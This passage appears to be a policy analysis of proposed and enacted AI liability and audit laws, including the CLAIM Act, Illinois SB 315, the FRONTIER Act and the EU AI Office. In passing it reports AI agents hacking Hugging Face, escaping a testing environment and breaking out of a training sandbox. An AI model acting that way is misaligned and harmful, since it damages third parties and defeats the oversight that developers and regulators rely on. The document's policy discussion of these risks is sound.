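The House proposal is at an earlier stage. On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. For example, a hospital hacked by an AI agent would be a third party if it had never bought anything from the agent's developer. The draft would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame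 unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have a narrower bill about hacking. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable, with civil and criminal penalties. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. That standard is closer to negligence than to Trahan's approach.

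Congress may be more receptive to these ideas next year. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing legislation on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters.

### The administration's position

The Trump administration also favors liability, though it prefers the laws already in force. At a House hearing on September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Congress not to exempt AI companies from liability (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," he told the committee. A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) quoted him calling the Hugging Face hack the "responsibility of the OpenAI management."

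Bessent said the companies were asking for such an exemption, which may be an overstatement. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies work out voluntary standards. Letting competitors discuss safety is very different from protecting them against victims' lawsuits. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill described earlier is a better example of what Bessent was criticizing.

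Existing law also probably cannot do what the administration wants. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents on who pays when an agent causes damage or how careful a developer has to be. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." In October, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) called for changes to the law to close such gaps. If Weil is right, opposing a liability exemption protects only victims who could win a lawsuit under existing law.

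### Where lawsuits may fail

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim still has to prove causation. If an attacker makes a poison using three chatbots, a chemistry textbook and years of laboratory training, the victims may never learn which of these made the difference. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see," because a few companies hold the evidence about a model's design and training. That argument concerns proof of negligence or a defect, and the kind of strict liability the institute wants would help with that, but it wouldn't help victims show which chatbot the attacker relied on.

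Supporters of liability have a partial answer. During a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over its logs, and an audit might show that the model could have given the attacker the missing step. In a statement to senators, LawAI suggested making developers strictly liable when criminals misuse stolen models or models whose weights the developer has published. This would stop a developer from blaming only the criminal, though victims would still need to show that the model contributed to the harm. Causation is much easier to prove when an AI agent does the damage itself, as in the Hugging Face hack. Liability is therefore better suited to accidents with agents than to biological or chemical attacks by people.

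Another objection is that courts act only after someone gets hurt. Weil replies that developers expect to be held liable and will take precautions to avoid paying damages. That works only if a developer believes it will still exist and have money when damages are due. The punitive damages he proposes strengthen the incentive, but they work only if smaller accidents are possible. In the example above, the smaller accident is 1,000 times as likely as the catastrophe, so a court would probably be able to act before the catastrophe. But a model might help someone start a pandemic without causing a smaller accident first. Even if a smaller accident does come first, a lawsuit can take years, and by then the developer may have released several more powerful models.

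Liability could also drive useful products off the market. The NTIA report quotes Anthropic's warning that holding developers "solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress in AI." Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues that a patchwork of state liability rules would hurt small developers in particular. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) sets out to rebut his argument.

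Strict liability could drive a beneficial product off the market even if courts decide every case correctly. Suppose a diagnostic tool saves 100 lives and causes one death each year, and its developer earns $8 million a year in fees. Under strict liability, the developer would owe $10 million for the death and might withdraw the tool. It could raise its price instead, but hospitals with little money might then stop using the tool. Under negligence, a careful developer would owe nothing and keep selling. Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of the scholars Weil was answering in 2024, has since offered a qualified defense of negligence for the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems, calling it the common law's most general and flexible kind of claim.

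One compromise is to keep negligence for everyday products and use strict liability only for the worst outcomes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, limits strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models. The diagnostic tool would probably be exempt. But strict liability would then apply mainly when the damage was most likely to exceed what the developer could pay. It would also not cover the smaller accidents that Weil wants to use to charge developers for catastrophic risk, so victims of those accidents would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

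## The case for audits required by law and backed by fines

Only someone who has been harmed can sue, so if a developer skips a promised biological-weapons test and nobody misuses the model, the developer saves money and faces no lawsuit. Supporters of compulsory audits want the government to discover the skipped test and fine the developer before anyone gets hurt. They would also keep victims' right to sue, so a developer that passed its audit and then caused harm would still have to defend itself in court.

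Illinois has already enacted a law like this. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a more demanding national version.

### Why audits would be compulsory

Voluntary audits tend to attract the companies with the fewest safety problems. Suppose four developers test their models carefully and a fifth cuts corners. Under a voluntary scheme such as California's SB 813, the careful four might hire auditors while the fifth declines, citing trade secrets. The public would then have no audit of the company it had most reason to worry about. A law requiring audits would cover the fifth company too.

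Requiring all developers by law to hire an auditor would also make it harder for careless companies to undercut careful ones. When audits are voluntary, a developer that delays a release by, say, three weeks for an audit may lose customers to a rival that skips one.

Supporters of the original SB 813 thought developers needed protection from lawsuits as an incentive to buy audits. If the law requires audits, developers have to buy them even without that incentive, so injured people keep their right to sue and can also use the published audit as evidence.

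Fines also avoid two problems with lawsuits. The state only has to show that the developer broke its safety framework, not that the breach injured anyone. The state can also collect a fine before a disaster bankrupts the developer. But fines don't compensate victims, so this approach keeps lawsuits as well.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary from the law firm Skadden, describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to act, saying many of them were "captive to special interests," the Daily Herald reported.

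The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53, so its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From January 1, 2028, these developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.

The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. It is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking.

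The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. The report must explain any material deviations and recommend ways to improve compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority to carry it out.

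The act doesn't define substantial compliance. Suppose a developer ran 39 of its 40 promised tests on time and finished the remaining test two days after release. Auditors could reasonably disagree about whether that was substantial compliance, especially if the late test was the biological-weapons test on the company's most capable model. A favorable report wouldn't necessarily prevent a fine, because the act penalizes any failure to comply with the framework and bases the amount on severity.

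Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must justify the redactions. The act doesn't give the officials a right to the unredacted report, so they might learn that the developer broke a promise without learning which test it skipped. The act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public may have to wait until well into 2028 or later for the first results.

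The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California and New York, only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and injured people keep their existing rights to sue for compensation.

Like California's law, SB 315 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face hack exposed this weakness in California's law.

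### How the FRONTIER Act would work

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. This official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and would license independent verification organizations (IVOs).

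The bill uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: large developers | FRONTIER Act: very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, with affiliates | Over $500 million in the previous year | Over $50 million in the past three years | Over $5 billion in the past three years |
| Spending on AI development | No minimum | At least $1 billion in the past three years | At least $10 billion in the past three years |
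| Outside check | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit, plus an adequacy assessment at least every six months |
| Maximum fine | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Who can sue for the fine | State attorney general | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |

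A developer that had raised billions from investors but earned only $100 million a year would be exempt from the Illinois audit. The FRONTIER Act would require it to have a compliance audit every year.

That audit would work much as it does in Illinois, although it would cover only whether the developer followed its framework. How useful any yearly audit is depends on what the company recorded at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but warns that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen. If nobody logged when a test ended, an auditor who arrives ten months later has to rely on people's memories. The bill requires companies to keep audit reports for years, but it doesn't expressly require them to log tests as they happen. The under secretary could add such logging to the minimum requirements.

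#### The adequacy assessment

Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The assessment would cover models the developer uses internally as well as those it releases. An IVO could report more often than every six months if the risks were changing quickly, and the under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

The IVO would have to decide whether the safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected losses from catastrophe. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $40 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. Its expected loss is $2 billion, so it passes. A model with the same risk but only $1 billion in expected benefits fails.

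People accept similar trade-offs with medicines, and the test is at least more definite than SB 813's original "acceptable mitigation of risk." But it may let developers skip cheap precautions. In the example, suppose $50 million of extra monitoring would halve the chance of catastrophe, reducing the expected loss by $1 billion. A court in a negligence case might well call a developer careless for not buying the monitoring. Under the bill, the model would pass without it because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

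The test also requires estimating benefits and putting a value on lives, and the bill doesn't specify how to do either. Each IVO would propose its own measurements when it applied for a license, and the under secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Two IVOs might therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

#### What happens after a bad assessment

Suppose an IVO finds that a very large developer isn't monitoring its internal AI agents closely enough. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, which prevents the developer from withholding the findings from the under secretary. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.

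By day 30, the developer must send the under secretary the opinion, the main findings and its framework. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment. If the IVO learns that a favorable finding no longer holds, it must report that within seven days, and a similar process begins with shorter deadlines.

These deadlines require the developer to respond, but the bill doesn't directly require it to fix the problem. A developer could meet the deadlines with a plan the IVO called inadequate. The under secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and much of the scheme's strength would depend on those rules. A developer that left the problem unfixed would still be taking a legal risk, because if the agents later caused harm, the victims' lawyers would want to show the jury a signed opinion that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

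The bill is much stricter about immediate dangers. An IVO that thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

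The developer could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. The bill would make this new power the only one that federal officials, including the president, could use to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill would close the incident-reporting gap in the California and Illinois laws by requiring developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to a model that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week.

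### Which state laws would survive

In return for these federal duties, states could no longer impose their own requirements on developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as examples of laws the bill would override. The bill refers to "new" obligations, so a state might be able to argue that its existing law survives, but the sponsors clearly intend otherwise.

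States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, including ordinary negligence law. They could also protect children, set rules for their own agencies' use of AI, and regulate businesses that use AI systems. SB 813 would probably survive because it doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. A state law making developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm might survive too, since it would concern compensation rather than disclosure, audits or reporting. Victims would be much less likely to recover damages from an IVO, because the bill would make IVOs immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes.

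The bill could leave a gap between state and federal rules, because it would override the state laws as soon as it took effect but give developers a year to publish federal safety frameworks and hire compliance auditors. Very large developers would have longer to get their adequacy assessments, until a year after the first IVO with room for clients got its license. If no qualified organization applied, that deadline would never arrive. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill, wants Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

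The bill does not explicitly link the federal duties to the limits on states, which could cause a more lasting problem. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay about the bill, warns that a court could strike down the federal disclosure rules and leave the limits on states in place, so there would be no disclosure rules at either level. The essay proposes adding one sentence to tie the duties and limits together.

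#### Changes from the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan first proposed most of these ideas in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released on June 4, 2026. The draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would have overridden that law, even though the law has little to do with catastrophic risk.

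Over seven weeks of revisions, the sponsors narrowed the limits on states to the three areas described above but removed the limits' three-year expiry. The June draft would have required outside audits every six months for all large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act requires six-monthly assessments only for very large developers and adds yearly compliance audits for a wider group.

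DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the draft's protection for employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. The new bill also leaves this out, which could make it harder to catch a developer that misleads its auditor, because insiders may be the only people who know. State whistleblower protections might still apply, since they don't clearly fall within the three areas.

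Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the June draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. After the revision, he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," though he still saw flaws. That quotation comes from *What They're Saying*, a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that collects praise for the bill.

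LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23 and had taken no further action by early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

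### Who supports an audit mandate

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said at a roundtable with lawmakers in September 2026 that the company supports parts of the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessments, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. An OpenAI policy document quoted by longform.social recommends that large developers hire a third party every year to "audit compliance with frontier safety requirements." This audit sounds closer to the Illinois audit than to the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment, so OpenAI's support for audits in general doesn't show that it would welcome the stricter assessment.

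Companies may have selfish reasons to want regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that well-funded labs already do everything OpenAI wants required, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. This is a reasonable worry about audits in general, but less so about the FRONTIER Act, because it covers companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and they can probably afford an auditor.

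The order in which the government introduces the rules also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint because it lists obligations, including audits, without stating what has to be in place first. For example, a requirement to test for dangerous hacking skills is of little use to an auditor until someone has developed a good test. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the under secretary to write rules and license IVOs before the adequacy assessments begin.

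Anthropic set out a plan in June 2026, before the FRONTIER Act existed. Quartz (2026) reported that the plan called for mandatory independent safety testing and for giving the government power to block or delay dangerous releases. It would cover models trained with as little as a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for computing power, if their developers earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The power to block releases may also be broader than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which require an imminent danger.

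Opponents of the June draft objected mainly to its limits on states. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours, and listed labor unions and consumer advocates as part of the "revolt." The narrower FRONTIER Act may address some of their concerns, since it would let states use consumer protection law against businesses that deploy AI. But Trahan's press release doesn't quote any labor unions among the bill's supporters.

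The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would let federal law override state laws only narrowly, and only after the federal law met minimum conditions. It also argues that private auditors can never substitute for the government's own authority to act. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would provide some of that authority, but the government would depend heavily on IVOs to notice dangers.

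Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply with a federal law instead, provided that law is at least as strict and also requires independent audits. A breach of the federal law then counts as a breach of the Illinois act. The FRONTIER Act would replace this arrangement with federal enforcement. Illinois could no longer set stricter audit rules, but its attorney general could opt in and sue for the federal fines, which are much larger than the state's.

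### How the fines compare with revenue

Even a large fine may be trivial for a frontier developer. The table below compares the maximum fines for a single violation with three illustrative levels of annual revenue.

| Annual revenue | Illinois: later violation ($3 million) | FRONTIER Act: violation lasting 30 days ($30 million) | FRONTIER Act: violation lasting a year ($365 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
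| $500 million | 0.6% | 6% | 73% |
| $2 billion | 0.15% | 1.5% | 18% |
| $20 billion | 0.015% | 0.15% | 1.8% |

A developer with $20 billion in revenue earns $3 million in about 80 minutes. Illinois could fine it separately for each violation, but the state's act, unlike the FRONTIER Act, doesn't count each day a violation continues as a new one. Counting each day makes it much more expensive for a developer to leave a problem unfixed.

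Daily fines apply less clearly to a broken promise about timing. If a developer releases a model without the biological-weapons test it promised to run before release, a court would have to decide how long the violation lasted. The government could argue that it continues until the developer runs the test. The developer could reply that it broke the promise only once, on release day, and owes at most $1 million.

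Daily fines could also be too small. Suppose skipping a test lets a developer release a model a month early, which is worth $200 million to it. Even if the government caught the violation and collected the maximum fine for all 30 days, $30 million in total, the developer would come out $170 million ahead. If it expected to get caught only half the time, it would expect to pay $15 million.

Developers would also face consequences besides fines. Customers and investors could read the published audit, and victims could use it in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general could also ask a judge to order the developer to comply. That might hurt more than a fine if the developer had to withdraw a popular model. But if lawmakers want the fine itself to deter the largest companies, they should tie it to revenue. Anthropic's June plan would do this, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei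 proposes government authority to block risky AI models*. At a hypothetical rate of 2 percent, the developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe $400 million for a single violation, while one with $500 million could owe $10 million.

### Whether developers would promise less

Compliance audits could reward developers for having weak safety frameworks. Suppose one developer promises to run 40 tests before every release, while another promises only to "conduct appropriate testing." If the first finishes one test late, the auditor reports a deviation and the attorney general can fine the developer. The second can run five easy tests and get a clean report. Anyone comparing the two audits might conclude that the second developer was safer.

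The first developer might then rewrite its framework to promise less. Illinois, like California, would allow this as long as the company explained the change publicly. Larger fines would make the problem worse by making every specific promise more expensive to break.

A compliance audit would still catch a developer that ignored its own framework, and the published framework would let outsiders see when a company had weakened its promises. But the audit might not change much if the framework only describes what the company already planned to do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of AI legislation through June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice had become law.

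The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments best answer this objection. An IVO could report that "appropriate testing" was too vague and that five easy tests revealed little about the model's dangers. The second developer would have to publish that criticism and send the under secretary a response, so it would lose the advantage of its vague promise. The first developer would have less reason to cut its 40 tests, since its IVO might find the remaining ones inadequate.

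How well this works would depend on whether IVOs can recognize inadequate safeguards and whether the under secretary makes developers fix them. It would leave out some companies capable of causing a catastrophe. A developer that had earned $4 billion and spent $9 billion on AI over the past three years would be too small for an adequacy assessment, even if its latest model were as dangerous as any other company's. The government's minimum requirements would be the main thing stopping such a developer from writing a weak framework and passing its audit every year.

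## The case for leaving commitments voluntary, and the case for a public supervisor

Private auditors and courts do most of the enforcing in the schemes described so far. Some critics object that nobody yet knows enough about AI safety to penalize developers for breaking their commitments. Others think the government should judge and stop dangerous models itself, rather than leave that to firms that developers hire.

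### How a promise can become a law

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes a cycle that begins when a company writes its own policy, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments then collect similar promises from several companies, as they did at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Companies learn which practices work, and those become industry norms. If some companies still ignore them, or if they prove too weak, a legislature can write stronger versions into law. Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations long before federal regulators built on them.

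Before AI companies made their current safety promises, Clark (2018), then at OpenAI, told a House subcommittee that norms agreed within the field could become "templates for law." Safety frameworks have since mostly followed that path. Companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them, and 16 months later California required large developers to publish and follow them.

Trying a rule as a voluntary commitment first gives legislators some evidence that it will work. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act as a warning. Congress passed it to protect the environment, but it has held up clean-energy projects for years. An early AI law could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a 2024 statute had required every developer to run a particular set of biology questions before release. By 2026, all the leading models might score close to 100 percent, making the test uninformative,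 but companies would still have to run it and auditors would still have to check that they had.

Penalties can also make companies promise less, and lawyers might have advised against some recent promises had they been enforceable. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the company had also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. If using the model on day 13 could have led to a $1 million penalty, Anthropic might not have made the 14-day rule public.

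Courts might block some mandates. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, cites *Washington Post v. McManus*, in which a federal court struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish information about political ads because it compelled speech. An AI company could challenge a disclosure law on the same ground, but a voluntary commitment would give it no law to challenge. This argument is stronger against mandatory publication than against mandatory audits.

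Good practice may also spread without laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and this kind of pressure can only work for practices that job candidates know and care about.

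Neither Wildeford nor Amodei wants safety commitments to stay voluntary permanently. Wildeford expects binding rules will probably be necessary, and Amodei's essay calls for legislation on testing, auditing and the pace of AI development. The Trump administration is much closer to favoring purely voluntary commitments.

### The latest voluntary offers

On September 29, 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing," according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start."

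The White House accord, the limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November and the compact that the UK is planning compare as follows.

| Offer | Status | Who would check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | An outside auditor that the company appoints | None |
| OpenAI's proposed limits on AI capability | Proposed November 30, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
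| Manchester Compact | UK hopes to agree it during its 2027 G20 presidency | Independent experts, not yet named | Not stated |

The accord calls for more outside checking than the 2023 White House commitments did. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), each company should build internal safety controls, assign a dedicated team to run them, and hire an auditor to verify that they work. An independent committee of the company's board would review the auditor's reports. If the reports go no further, customers and prosecutors will learn nothing from them. The accord also creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

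#### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. An auditor could check compliance by running the model on text that was not in its training data.

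A limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is much easier to verify than a promise to be careful, but perplexity is a poor guide to danger. A developer might stop improving its model's text prediction and then train it intensively to hack, which could make it much more dangerous without breaching the limit. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

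Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman don't say where to set the limit, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. OpenAI had already called for common measurements and incident reporting in September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, so some of the missing detail may follow.

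#### The Manchester Compact

UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on four "guardrails," according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

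The check on whether developers are managing risks sounds like an adequacy assessment rather than a compliance audit. The UK's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has offered the institute's help with independent evaluations, but for now companies can decline it, as they could after the Bletchley summit in 2023.

### Promises that nobody enforces

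Keeping a voluntary promise can be expensive if competitors don't make the same one. In September an AI agent broke out of the sandbox where OpenAI was training it. Constantin reports that the company says it then stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time, "at a real competitive cost." Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year if both pause for safety work. If only one pauses, it loses $3 billion in sales to the other. Each earns more by carrying on, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer the safer world where both pause. Wildeford calls this a prisoner's dilemma and thinks it may require outside enforcement.

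Companies can also abandon a promise when it becomes inconvenient, as Google did with its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Turning promises into law also takes time, and often a disaster that people can learn from. In 1911 a dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Wildeford worries that an AI disaster might be too large to learn from, or that AI might develop too fast for a process that took decades in aviation. Someone who expects only small accidents has much less reason to hurry promises into law.

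Companies might praise voluntary standards while lobbying against the laws that should follow them. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI liked OpenAI's ideas on auditing and incident reporting, but pointed to OpenAI executives' role in Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. Even when a company does ask for a law, Congress may not listen. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

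Three years before the accord, *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023) proposed a middle course in which companies would set deadlines, accept independent audits, and agree with civil society groups on consequences for breaking their commitments. The accord includes the audits but not the consequences.

### Why a public supervisor might do better

Supporters of public supervision want an official body to examine the models and order changes itself. Their first objection to private certifiers would be that they lack democratic legitimacy. Under the original SB 813, each certifier would have proposed how much risk was acceptable, although nobody had elected it. Burnham argues that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public."

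A government can get better access to information than a private auditor can. Judging whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent may require classified knowledge that a private auditor can't lawfully have. An official body can also demand documents without negotiating a contract, and it doesn't depend on the developer to rehire it.

Only a government can order a dangerous model off the market. A private auditor can refuse to certify the model or warn others, but the developer can keep running it until an official or a court steps in.

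### The EU's code and the AI Office

The European Union has gone furthest toward public supervision. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties apply regardless of what a developer has promised, so it gains little by writing a vague safety framework.

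The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first companies to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

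A company that signs the code can use it to show compliance with the Act, and the Commission focuses on whether the company follows the code. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Injured people may still be able to sue signatories under separate product liability law.

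The safety chapter calls for developers to use qualified independent evaluators in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. Because few qualified evaluators are available, developers might use the second exception often.

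The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so it doesn't have to rely on evaluators the company chose. Its access can extend to the source code. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

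The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is enough to incur a fine. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, 200 times what Illinois could charge for a repeat violation.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Models already on sale when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, to delay the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models. The AI Office has had its strongest powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

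### American power without published rules

The US government has shown that a public authority can act quickly and may explain little. Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight on June 2, 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review powerful new models before release. PPC Land reported that, after pushback from the industry and Sacks, the signed order cut this to 30 days. Sacks had reportedly warned Trump that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing, which a future administration might abuse.

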